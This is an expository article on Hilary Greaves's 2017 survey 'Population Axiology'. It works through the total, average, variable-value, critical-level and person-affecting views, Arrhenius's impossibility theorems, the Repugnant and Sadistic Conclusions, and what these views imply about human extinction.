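# Hilary Greaves's "Population Axiology" (2017) and the ethics of human extinction

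## The question the survey asks, and the total and average views

Population axiology is the part of moral philosophy that ranks outcomes that differ in who, or how many people, ever live. Its central question is how to weigh the number of lives against their quality. For example, is a world of eight billion fairly happy people better or worse than a world of four billion very happy ones? *Population Axiology* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, is a short survey of the competing answers, published in the journal *Philosophy Compass*. Greaves worked on the philosophy of physics before turning to ethics. Her home page lists her as founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from 2017 to 2022, though the institute dates its founding to 2018. The institute studied how people can do the most good, and it closed at the end of July 2025.

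"Population Axiology" concludes that every proposed view faces at least one serious objection, and that a series of impossibility theorems shows that this is unavoidable. Choosing an axiology therefore looks to Greaves like "a choice of which intuition one is least unwilling to give up", though she does not say which intuition that should be.

The survey discusses neither human extinction nor AI. Its nearest practical example is in the opening paragraph, where Greaves asks how much people should do to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. The omission reflects the article's scope more than her interests. In an April 2016 talk at Cambridge, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, she had already applied several of the same views to extinction and listed AI among the man-made risks. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017),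 published in the same month as the survey, asks near the start how important it is to lower the risks of human extinction. Anyone who cites the survey for a conclusion about extinction is adding a step that Greaves takes in other work.

### Outcomes, populations and well-being

An ethics that takes the population as fixed is enough for many decisions, because the agent has no reason to expect them to affect who will be born. But a couple deciding whether to have another child cannot take the population as fixed. Neither can a donor thinking of paying for condoms in the developing world, or a health service choosing between saving the young and saving the old, since the young may go on to have children.

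Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the terms for most later work, pointed out how easily choices change who exists. He argued that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, though they might have had a different child. Given enough time, a policy that alters when people meet and have children will change the identities of everyone alive, but not necessarily their number. The total and average views disagree only when the number of people changes.

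An axiology ranks outcomes and does not by itself tell anyone what to do. Consequentialists need one because they hold that the rightness of an act depends entirely on how good its outcome is, but Greaves argues that non-consequentialists need one too. Someone may believe that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do, or that people may sometimes put their own projects ahead of the greater good. Within those limits, that person must still count it in favour of an act that it would make things go better, and so needs some view of what "better" means. Greaves mentions in a footnote that John Taurek and Philippa Foot disagreed. As late as 2023, her home page listed the extent to which every plausible moral theory must include something very close to an axiology as one of the topics she was working on, so the matter was perhaps less settled than the survey's brisk treatment suggests.

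Each outcome is a whole history, from the remote past to the remote future, and its population is everyone who ever lives in it. A birth adds a person to that population, and the person remains part of it after dying. An early death shortens a life and, if the lost years would have been good, lowers the well-being in that life.

A person's well-being level is a single number for how good their whole life is for them. Philosophers usually assume that the differences between these numbers are meaningful, so that moving from 10 to 30 is twice the improvement of moving from 50 to 60. Some views also need a meaningful zero, usually the level above which a life is worth living.

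The position of zero on the welfare scale can determine which of two populations has the larger total. A group of 100 people at level 10 has a total of 1,000, while a group of 300 people at level 5 has a total of 1,500. But if the line for a life worth living should have been set at what is now level 4, everyone's number drops by four. The small group then has the larger total, 600 against 300. The ranking by average doesn't change, because the small group's average is higher both before the shift (10 against 5) and after it (6 against 1).

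Greaves simplifies the discussion in two ways. First, she holds other values fixed, such as whether people get what they deserve or share a culture, and compares outcomes on well-being alone. This does not commit her to thinking that nothing else matters. Second, she assumes that the utilitarian ranking is correct when the population is fixed: more total well-being is better, and how it is spread among people makes no difference in itself. Egalitarians would object, as would prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Greaves answers that one could build egalitarian or prioritarian versions of all the views she surveys, and most of the discussion would be unchanged.

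If two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with the higher total wellbeing also has the higher average, since the average is the total divided by that number. Once the numbers differ, the two rankings can differ too, and someone who is a utilitarian about fixed populations can accept either the total or the average view.

### The total view

On the total view, which Greaves calls Totalism, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of well-being. In symbols:

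V = (number of people) × (average well-being)

The strongest case for it is simple. Lives worth living are good things, and more of a good thing is better. Parfit asks the reader to imagine a couple who cannot decide whether to have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, nobody else would be worse off on balance, and the couple's own reasons for and against are evenly matched. If the child's good life makes the outcome better, as the total view implies, then they have a moral reason to have the child, and it might tip the scale. (They may have no duty to do so. A reason can be weak, and other reasons can outweigh it.)

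Most people also accept some trade of quality for quantity. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, notes that almost everyone would think our world of about eight billion people better than a world with only one person, slightly happier than our average. But if the number of people matters, one has to say how much it matters. On the total view, a large enough increase in numbers makes up for any loss of quality that leaves everyone's welfare above zero.

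The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any outcome, however good, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. For example, 10 billion people with wonderful lives at level 100 have a total of 1 trillion. If there were instead 2 trillion people at level 1, with lives only just worth living, the total would be 2 trillion, so the total view ranks that outcome higher. The same argument works for any first population, however large and happy. Divide its total by any small positive level, and any population larger than the result, living at that level, will have a larger total.

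Parfit named the conclusion and found it very hard to accept. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had earlier come near it when he denied that population should stop growing at the point where average happiness is greatest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes him as close to acknowledging the implication. Parfit made the conclusion vivid by observing that the greatest mass of milk might be found in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. He asks us to picture the lives in the enormous population as uniformly poor in quality, with very little happiness in them, though a life could also be barely worth living because great joys just about compensate for great agonies.

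Nobody will ever face this choice, because with limited resources, creating a vast population with lives barely worth living would never in practice produce the most happiness. Adding people to a crowded planet may reduce everyone else's well-being by more than the new lives contain, which lowers the total. The total view therefore does not imply that people should have as many children as possible. Parfit still thought the example was a fair test. He contrasted it with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being who gets so much happiness from resources that, on utilitarian grounds, everybody else ought to be sacrificed to it. We cannot picture such a being, because its life would have to be millions of times better than the best we know. But we can imagine a life barely worth living, and a very large number of such lives. Only a shortage of resources rules out such a population,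 and a theory of what makes outcomes better should give acceptable answers even without that shortage.

Defenders of the total view can instead reply that we should distrust the intuition. People are bad at grasping how very many small amounts add up. They may also take "barely worth living" to describe a bad life, when by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. *Population Ethics* reports an argument that a life with no goods except "muzak and potatoes", a stock example in the literature, is not worth living. If so, readers who recoil from a world full of such lives are judging the wrong case. These points weaken the intuition as evidence, but they give no further reason to think the enormous population better. For that, defenders still rely on the thought that more of a good thing is better.

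### The average view

The obvious alternative is to drop the number of people from the formula. On the average view, or Averagism, the better outcome is the one with the higher average:

V = average well-being

On the average view, the population of 10 billion people at level 100 is better than the population of 2 trillion at level 1, because its average is 100 times higher, and adding more people at level 1 cannot change that. The view also appeals to people who do not see why population size should matter for its own sake. In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) writes sympathetically that the number of future people seems unimportant to many of us, provided there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and the population continues.

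The average has to include everyone who ever lives. If it covered only those alive after we act, then, as Parfit noted, we could improve the world by killing everybody except the most ecstatic people. Counting all lives avoids this implication, because the victims' shortened lives lower the average.

It does not remove the next one. Start from 100 people at level 10 and compare two ways of adding to them.

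| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Add one person at −10 | 101 | 990 | about 9.8 |
| Add 100 people at +5 | 200 | 1,500 | 7.5 |

On the average view, it is better to add the one person at −10, whose life is worse than no life at all, than the hundred people at +5, whose lives are worth living. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion: it is sometimes better to add people with negative well-being than people with positive well-being.

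Newcomers lower the average whenever their welfare is below it, even if their lives are good. The miserable person falls 20 short of the existing average, and that shortfall is spread over 101 people. The hundred newcomers fall only 5 short each, but their combined shortfall is 500, spread over 200 people. Even five people at +5 would bring the average down to about 9.76, which is lower than it would be after adding one person at −10. The total view gives the expected answer here, since total welfare is 1,500 with the hundred newcomers and 990 with the miserable person.

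When most lives are terrible, the average view has a harsher implication than the Sadistic Conclusion, in which adding miserable lives was only the lesser of two evils. Parfit imagines a hell in which tyrants torment almost everyone and truthfully announce that if their victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, the victims ought to have them. If one person is at −100 and a million more are added at −99, the average rises slightly, so the million additional lives of agony count as an improvement.

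The average view also violates the Mere Addition Principle. Under this principle, if one outcome differs from another only by including extra people, all with lives worth living, then it is not worse. This seems hard to deny, since the principle does not require the larger outcome to be better. In the table, adding the hundred people at +5 is such an addition. It leaves the first hundred exactly as well off as before, but the average view ranks the result as worse.

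Parfit used Eve and Adam to show what is odd about the average view. He imagined one history in which only they ever live, with wonderful lives, and another in which a billion billion other people live instead, nearly as well. The average view prefers the first history. Parfit found this hard to believe but not absurd, because it is some loss that no one in the second history lives quite as well as Eve and Adam would have. He then changed the second history so that Eve and Adam live their wonderful lives in it too, alongside the billion billion others. The average view still ranks it as worse than the first, though Parfit could find nothing that had been lost.

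Greaves is more cautious about the Mere Addition Principle than Parfit's example might lead a reader to be, noting that many people are willing to give it up on reflection. Those who do must explain how an outcome can become worse when the only change is the addition of people who are glad to be alive and harm nobody. The Sadistic Conclusion is the stronger objection to the average view, because someone who accepts that adding these people makes an outcome worse may still be unwilling to prefer adding a life of misery instead.

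Another objection to the average view is that whether a birth today is good may depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose a child born today would have a life at level 10. The birth raises the average and makes things better if the people who have lived up to now averaged 8, but lowers it and makes things worse if they averaged 12, even though the child's life and the birth's effects on everyone alive are the same in both cases. Parfit commented that research in Egyptology "cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". The survey only points to his discussion in a footnote, but in her 2016 talk Greaves named the argument the Egyptology objection and used it alongside the Sadistic Conclusion to argue that the average view is implausible.

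One could revise the average view to exclude the dead and count only present and future people. Parfit objected with a case in which a disease makes nearly everyone sterile and French scientists produce just enough antidote for France. Without the disease, people everywhere would soon have had lives well worth living, though never quite as good as French ones. Once the other nations die out, the French are slightly worse off than they would have been, because they get no new foreign art or technology. But the average over present and future lives is higher, because billions of good but slightly less good lives are never lived. The revised view therefore ranks the future with the disease as better.

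Grill proposes taking the average well-being of each generation, or of each birth cohort, and adding these averages up. On this view, how well the ancient Egyptians lived doesn't affect the value of a birth today, because they belong to a different generation. But the value of the birth still depends on how well the child's contemporaries live, including people on other continents whom the child will never affect, and it is not clear why their well-being should be any more relevant than the Egyptians'.

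Summing the cohort averages has a worse problem, which neither the total nor the average view shares. Suppose the first cohort contains Ann at level 10 and Bob at level 2, and the second contains Cat and Dan, both at level 2. The averages are 6 and 2, which sum to 8. If Bob is instead born a few days later, just inside the second cohort, and all four people are one unit worse off, the first cohort averages 9 and the second averages 1. The sum rises to 10, although the same four people exist and each has a worse life.

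## Views built to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and the impossibility theorems

The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion and the average view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, so philosophers have looked for a view that avoids both. Most of their proposals change how much an extra life counts. On a variable value view, an extra life counts for less the more people there already are. On a critical-level view, adding a life improves the outcome only if that life's well-being is above a fixed threshold.

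### Variable value views

If only ten people were ever going to live, creating an eleventh happy person might seem more worthwhile than adding the same person to a population of 100 billion. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced a view of this kind in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng made it precise in 1989. It multiplies the average by a function of the number of people:

V = (average well-being) × g(number of people)

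The function g rises as the population grows, but more and more slowly, and it never exceeds a ceiling, g*. For example, g(n) = 100n/(n + 100) has a ceiling of 100. Ten people count as about 9, so the view ranks small populations much as the total view does. Ten thousand people count as 99 and twenty thousand as 99.5, so the ranking of large populations depends almost entirely on average welfare.

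With this function, a hundred people at level 10 score 10 × 50 = 500. A population at level 1 scores less than 100 however large it is, so it can never be better than the hundred. It can be better than a small enough group at level 10. Ten people at level 10 score about 91, while 2,000 people at level 1 score about 95. The function still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because that conclusion is a claim about every outcome and the hundred people are an exception.

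The view implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person at −10 to the hundred people at level 10 lowers the score from 500 to about 493, while adding a hundred people at +1 lowers it to about 367. The results are worse in larger populations. Starting from 10,000 people at level 10, it is better on this view to add one person in agony at −100 (a score of 989) than 10,000 people at +9 (945).

Ng's own function has the same problem, as Arrhenius (2000) showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Ng granted that his view violates the Mere Addition Principle, but replied that if g flattens slowly enough, the violations arise only when the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else or the population is already very large. But the more slowly g flattens, the closer the view comes to the total view, and so to something like the Repugnant Conclusion. The reply also doesn't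 help when most lives are terrible. With the function above, a hundred people at −100 score −5,000, and adding another hundred at −40 raises the score to about −4,667, so the view counts the addition as an improvement.

In 1991 Theodore Sider described a variable value view without these defects, which Greaves calls Geometrism. It lists the people with positive well-being from best off to worst off and gives them weights of 1, 1/r, 1/r² and so on, where r is a constant slightly above 1. People with negative well-being go on a separate list, worst off first, with the same weights. The score is the weighted sum of both lists. If r = 1.1, the weights on a list never add up to more than 11, so a population in which everyone has well-being 1 cannot score above 11. Adding a good life always raises the score and adding a bad life always lowers it, so Geometrism also satisfies the Mere Addition Principle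 and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

A drawback of Geometrism is that it favours people who are already well off. With r = 1.1, two people at 100 and 20 score about 118.2, while two people at 61 each score about 116.5, although the second pair has more well-being in total and shares it equally. (Greaves compares the first pair with two people at 65 each, but Geometrism ranks the first pair higher in that example only if r is above about 1.29.) Geometrism therefore violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, the principle that, of two outcomes with the same number of people, one with perfect equality and a higher total is better. This principle is hard to give up because, although utilitarians think equality has no value in itself, hardly anyone thinks that inequality makes up for a loss of total well-being.

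Arrhenius credits the philosopher Krister Bykvist with another objection. Suppose a hundred people have terrible lives at welfare −100, and we can add one more person at −100 together with one person at +1. Geometrism gives the new bad life very little weight because there are already a hundred others like it, so it subtracts less than 0.01 from the score. The life at +1 is the only good one, so it gets full weight and adds 1. Geometrism therefore ranks adding both people as an improvement. Sider did not believe the view and offered it only to show that a variable value view can satisfy the Mere Addition Principle.

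### Critical-level views

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed a different approach, and the philosopher John Broome has worked out a version of it. It subtracts a constant α, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up:

V = (number of people) × (average well-being − α)

Like the total view, the critical-level view makes the value of an extra life depend only on how good that life is, and not on, say, how well the ancient Egyptians lived. It also satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, because it ranks populations of the same size as the total view does. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as usually stated. If α = 2, each person at level 1 subtracts 1 from the score, so a vast population of them is very bad.

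Greaves presents the choice of the critical level, α, as a dilemma. If α is 2, then 10 billion people at level 100 score 980 billion, and 10 trillion people at level 2.1 score 1 trillion. The second population is better on this view, though its members live only just above the critical level. If a life at 2.1 is still a poor one, this result is close to the Repugnant Conclusion, which the view was meant to avoid.

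Raising α until a life at the critical level is a good one removes that worry but makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. With α = 10, adding one person at −20 changes the score by −30, while adding a hundred people at +9 changes it by −100, so on this view it is better to create the one miserable person than the hundred people with decent lives. Arrhenius points out a stronger implication: for any population of people with negative well-being, there is a worse one in which everyone has positive well-being. For example, a million people at −100 score −110 million, while 120 million people at +9 score −120 million.

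A small positive α makes the second problem less severe, because the only lives worth living that then count against an outcome are those with welfare barely above zero. But adding enough of those lives is still worse than adding any given amount of misery.

### A simple impossibility theorem

Parfit hoped that someone would find a satisfactory axiology, which he called Theory X. An impossibility theorem proves that no axiology can satisfy every condition on some list. Each condition may look compelling, and the proof does not show which one is false. A simple example, adapted from Parfit's "Mere Addition Paradox", uses three premises.

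The first premise, Dominance Addition, says that an outcome improves if everyone already in it becomes better off and the only other change is the addition of people with lives worth living. The second is Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. The third is transitivity, which says that if Z is better than B, and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Let A contain 100 people at level 100. B contains the same people at level 101 and another 100,000 people at level 1. Dominance Addition implies that B is better than A. In Z, all 100,100 people are at level 1.2. Z has a higher total than B (120,120 rather than 110,100) and everyone in it is equal, so Non-Anti-Egalitarianism implies that Z is better than B. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

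The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because however good A is, adding enough people at a low enough positive level will bring the average in B below any positive level we choose for Z. So the three premises imply the Repugnant Conclusion, and anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject at least one premise.

| View | A | B | Z | Step it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 110,100 | 120,120 | None |
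| Average | 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 | A to B |
| Variable value, g as above | 5,000 | 110 | 120 | A to B |
| Critical level, α = 2 | 9,800 | −90,100 | −80,080 | A to B |
| Geometrism, r = 1.1 | 1,100 | 1,111 | 13 | B to Z |

People who already reject the Mere Addition Principle may well reject the step from A to B too, perhaps because B is so unequal, even though the original people gain. They will not worry much about a theorem that relies on Dominance Addition.

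### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems, and several of them replace Dominance Addition with a ban on sadistic choices. The sixth, which he set out in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), says that no population axiology satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is at one level that is higher than anyone's level in the second, the first is better.
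- General Non-Extreme Priority: for any well-being level, there is some number n such that, whoever else exists, n people with very good lives and one person at that level are at least as good as n people with lives barely worth living and one person slightly above that level.
- Non-Elitism: take any three levels, with the top one slightly above the middle one and the middle one above the bottom one. There is some number n such that n + 1 people at the middle level are at least as good as one person at the top and n at the bottom, whoever else exists between the top and bottom levels.
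- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of people at some negative level such that, whoever else exists, adding any number of people at any positive level is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of people with very bad lives such that, whoever else exists, adding some number of people with very good lives is at least as good as adding the very bad lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

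Arrhenius first worded the last condition slightly more weakly, so that the number of very bad lives could depend on who else exists, but the theorem's proof requires one number that works in every case. Thomas corrects this problem in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*.

Weak Non-Sadism requires only that there be some amount of misery that is never better to add than any number of good lives. That amount could be as great as a trillion lives of torture. Critical-level views still violate the condition, because adding enough good lives just below the critical level is worse than adding any fixed amount of misery.

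Weak Quality Addition is the condition that the total view violates. It rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which a population of wonderful lives is worse than one made up of terrible lives and lives barely worth living. On the total view, 10 billion people at welfare level 100 are worse than 10 billion at −100 plus 3 trillion at level 1, because total welfare is 1 trillion in the first population and 2 trillion in the second. Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness might accept the original Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one.

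The proof uses Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, which each allow one person to become slightly worse off in return for gains to enough other people. Repeating such steps many times can take someone from a very good life to a very bad one, provided that a finite series of slight differences connects the two.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Greaves notes that every known theorem assumes that we must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or some close relative of it. We can therefore escape all the theorems by accepting all of these conclusions, and the total view satisfies the remaining conditions. The philosophers Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer recommend accepting them. They treat the theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, because they find the other premises more credible than the intuition against it. They also suspect that when people compare the two populations,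 they imagine being members and so prefer the smaller one out of self-interest.

Twenty-nine researchers, including Greaves, Broome, Ng and Tännsjö, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). They agree that implying the conclusion is not enough to make an axiology inadequate, though they disagree about why. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion itself. They also quote Parfit, who said late in his career that it had been a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

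In the forum discussion of *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), one commenter objected that its joint-statement format had "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority". Dean Spears, one of the 29 signatories, answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The complaint gives some reason not to treat the signatures as evidence, but the statement's arguments do not depend on who signed it.

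One of those arguments is that rival views have repugnant implications too. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) consider adding people to an existing population. Suppose a million people live at level zero. Adding a hundred people at level 100 raises the average to about 0.01, while adding 100 million people at level 1 raises it to about 0.99. On the average view, adding the 100 million lives barely worth living is therefore better, and the same is true on the variable value view. This weakens the claim that these views avoid repugnant trade-offs, though they still differ from the total view, on which the lives barely worth living are better even when nobody else exists.

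### Denying a single scale of well-being

Another escape is to deny that a series of slight differences connects every pair of lives. Thornley's doctoral thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born may choose either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster's life of mild pleasures, which can be as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's was, even if every extra day made the oyster's life slightly better.

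Lexical views make sense of this by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and love and one for lower goods such as pleasure. The first number decides every comparison unless it is tied, as the first letter does in a dictionary. To rank populations, one adds up each kind of good separately and compares the totals in the same way. If lives barely worth living contain no higher goods, no number of them can equal one life that contains some. Thomas, Jacob Nebel and others have developed such views, and the simplest version satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions. His proof needs a series of slight losses leading from Haydn's life to the oyster's, and on this view there is no such series.

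Thornley objects that the steps can be small in probability even when they are large in well-being. Raising one person's risk of losing all autonomy by one in 10^100 seems a good exchange for giving more pleasure to as many other people as you like. But 10^100 such exchanges make the loss certain, and if each is acceptable then, by transitivity, so is the whole series. A lexical view rejects the whole series, so it must reject at least one of the exchanges, however many people would benefit.

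Budolfson and Spears add an objection that does not involve risk. On a lexical view, giving one person an extra minute of opera could outweigh condemning everyone else to lives of nothing but severe intestinal pain, if opera is a higher good and the pain only a lower bad. A defender could classify severe pain as a higher bad, but would then need to say where the line between higher and lower bads falls, and the objection from risk would remain wherever they drew it.

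### Incomplete rankings and other ways out

Some outcomes may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. Such incomparability alone does not avoid the sixth theorem's conclusion, because Arrhenius never assumes that every pair of populations is comparable. It helps only if one of the comparisons in his five conditions fails.

Critical-range views allow many such failures. They count one outcome as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every critical level in a range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, a heaven of 1,000 people at 100 is better than a hell of 1,000 people at −100. But if 50,000 people at level 5 are added to heaven, it scores −160,000 at a critical level of 10, while hell scores −110,000. Heaven still scores higher at a critical level of 0, so the two are now incomparable, even though everyone added has a good life. Thornley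 counts this among the strongest objections to critical-range views.

The economist Norihito Sakamoto (2024) argues in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that a complete ranking can avoid both conclusions, but only by giving up one of two assumptions. One is that if we add a person at level zero to a happy population, a large enough improvement in everyone else's life can make up for it. Sakamoto's formula without this assumption adds two terms. The first grows with total well-being but has a ceiling, and the second is a kind of average that falls to zero if anyone is at or below zero. Adding a single person at level zero to a "galactic utopia" of trillions can therefore cause a loss that no benefit to the others can make up for.

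Sakamoto's other ranking gives up continuity, the assumption that tiny changes in well-being do not cause sudden reversals in the ranking. It puts avoiding negative lives ahead of everything else, so one slightly bad life outweighs any gain to happy people. Sakamoto concedes that these solutions are superficial, and proves that, again, no ranking can satisfy slightly stronger versions of the two requirements together with standard assumptions.

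The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that some people's happiness can make up for the suffering of others. General Non-Extreme Priority assumes that it can, because the condition lets large gains to many people outweigh a slight worsening of one life that may already be terrible. Rejecting this assumption means that no benefit to any number of people could justify making such a life slightly worse. Other philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive, or let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other options are available, as some person-affecting views do.

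Giving up consequentialism does not help, since on Greaves's view non-consequentialists need an axiology too. Arrhenius has also proved versions of the theorems that replace "is better than" with "ought to choose rather than". In the simple argument, for example, nobody's rights are at stake in the choice between A, B and Z, yet someone may feel that they ought to choose B over A, Z over B, and A over Z. If all three are available and these duties still hold, whichever outcome they choose, they ought to have chosen another.

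## Person-affecting views: is it neutral to create people?

On all the views so far, an outcome's value depends on the well-being in it, no matter whose it is. Many people object that happiness matters because it is good for someone, and that if a person never exists, no one misses out on it. In an often-quoted line from 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

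Few of us would blame a couple who could have a child with a good life but decide that they would be happier without one. It also seems that the child's good life would give them no moral reason to have the child, not even one that their own interests outweigh. The total view implies that they have at least a weak reason, and many people find even that unacceptable.

Greaves uses the name "Neutrality Principle" for the underlying claim that adding a person, without affecting anyone else's well-being, makes an outcome neither better nor worse. On the total view, this is true only if the added person's well-being is zero, and on the average view, only if it equals the existing average.

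As stated, the principle also covers people whose lives would be nothing but pain, and most of its supporters do not want to be neutral about creating them. They instead accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Narveson discussed the asymmetry in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends it as the claim that we have a strong reason not to create a life that will foreseeably not be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

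McMahan objects that if a child's future misery counts against creating the child, then a child's future happiness should count in favour. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering meets this condition. Roberts grants that a happy child who is never born also loses something, but that loss doesn't count because the child never exists. Roberts gives the example of a kitten that you are holding and could either rescue or mistreat. Creating twenty happy kittens would not make up for mistreating this one. This is persuasive, but McMahan could accept it and still think that creating twenty happy kittens is worth something.

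### Four ways to build a ranking on neutrality

John Broome showed that the simplest reading of neutrality, on which adding a person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before, cannot be right. Suppose we could add the same person at welfare level 5 or at level 100. If both outcomes are exactly as good as not adding the person, they are exactly as good as each other. But the second is better, since it is better for the new person and no worse for anyone else. Roberts responds by restricting neutrality to cases where no available alternative is better for the added person. Adding someone at level 5 is then neutral if the only alternative is not to create them, but it makes things worse if they could have been added at level 100.

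Another approach leaves some people out of the calculation. Presentism counts only people who exist now. Greaves tests it with two possible futures containing only people who are yet to be born. Everyone's life is blissful in one and hellish in the other. Presentism ranks the two as equally good, and it has few if any serious defenders.

Actualism is more popular. It counts everyone who actually exists at some time, including future people, but not those who merely could have existed. Suppose the choice is between a blissful future and a mediocre one, with different people in each. Only the people in the future that comes about are actual, so actualism ranks that future as better, even if it is the mediocre one. The ranking therefore depends on which future comes about, although the futures themselves are the same either way.

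Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Peter Singer has discussed it with sympathy and David Heyd has defended it. Suppose x and y have these levels of well-being in three possible outcomes:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| y | 1 | 100 | does not exist |

When all three outcomes are available, only x is certain to exist, so A is better than B because x has 11 rather than 10. The 99 units that y loses don't count. If C is not available, both people are certain to exist, and B is better than A because the total is 110 rather than 12. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether we could have chosen C, even if nobody intended to choose it.

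Harm-minimising views do better in this case. They compare each person's well-being with the best that person could have had:

harm to a person in an outcome = (that person's highest well-being in any available outcome) − (that person's well-being in this outcome)

On these views, the best outcome is the one with the least total harm to the people who exist in it. In A the harm is 99, all of it to y. In B it is 1, because x could have had 11, and in C it is also 1. So B and C tie for best, and A is worst. These views also imply that adding one happy person is neutral when nothing else changes, because nobody is harmed either way.

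The ranking still depends on which options are available. Suppose we can create someone at level 90, create the same person at level 100, or create nobody. Creating the person at 90 involves a harm of 10, because they could have been at 100, while creating nobody involves no harm. Creating nobody therefore ranks higher, even though the life at 90 would be wonderful. Greaves thinks a different problem is more serious. If two futures contain entirely different people, nobody in either could have been better off, so both contain zero harm and rank as equally good, even if one is blissful and the other barely worth living. Such cases are not rare, because policies easily change who is born.

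Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, solves this by matching the people in one future with counterparts in the other, although they are different individuals. Someone in the mediocre future is then harmed because their counterpart in the blissful future is better off. But this has an awkward implication for extinction. In a forum discussion, Meacham considered a choice between three futures: one with three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, one with three people at level 2, and one with nobody. The person at level 1 in the first future has a counterpart at level 2 in the second, and someone at level 2 in the second has a counterpart at level 3 in the first. Each of these futures therefore contains one unit of harm, while the empty future contains none. Minimising harm seems to require choosing the empty future, although everyone in the other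 two would have a life worth living.

On the last approach, outcomes with different populations are often incomparable. On an early view of Heyd's, they are incomparable whenever they differ by even one person. Ralf Bader limits this to outcomes with different numbers of people. He argues in *Person-affecting utilitarianism* that comparing totals across different numbers would require us to compare existing with never existing in terms of what is good for a person. Incomparability avoids Broome's argument because adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding them at level 100 can each be incomparable with adding nobody, even though adding them at 100 is better than adding them at 5.

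But it avoids the problem by ruling out comparisons that seem obvious. If adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell, Heyd's and Bader's views both imply that the result is not worse. Greaves allows that some outcomes may be incomparable but thinks that accepting this much incomparability throws out "the baby with the bathwater".

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) adds a difficulty involving chance. Suppose that under one option, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live at level 10 or neither is born. Under a second option, the toss decides which one of them is born, to live at level 11. Each has a one-in-two chance of existing under either option, and the second offers a slightly better life, so it seems better for both. But the second option always leads to one person, while the first leads to two or none, so on Bader's view no possible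 result of the second is better than any possible result of the first. Defenders of the view must either deny that the second option is better or accept that an option can be better without having any better result.

Some defenders of person-affecting views think it is a virtue that the views' verdicts depend on the available options. Whether parents have done right by a child surely depends on what else they could have done for that child. Giving a child a life at level 1 seems generous if the alternative was no life at all, but neglectful if the alternative was a life at level 100. This dependence also offers a way to avoid the impossibility theorems. But this argument from what parents owe their children better supports an account of how people should choose than an account of which outcome is better, because an axiology is supposed to rank outcomes whether or not anyone chose them.

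### Would extinction be better?

Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes people infertile but improves their lives. Suppose everyone alive takes it and rises from level 8 to level 10. Humanity ends with them, and a vast number of people who would have lived at level 10 never exist. McMahan thinks this outcome is worse because those people never exist. On Roberts's view it cannot be worse, because nobody who exists in it could have been better off. Roberts holds that extinction, other things equal, is neither better nor worse than survival.

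McMahan admits that rejecting neutrality also has unwelcome implications. If we have only a weak reason to create happy people, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe. If the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry has a much worse implication, which is that extinction would be an improvement. Suppose the last few people on Earth would be equally happy with or without children. If they have children, billions of people will live, most of them happily, but a few will be miserable. According to the asymmetry, the misery is a reason against creating these people, but the happiness is no reason to create them, so it would be better for humanity to die out.

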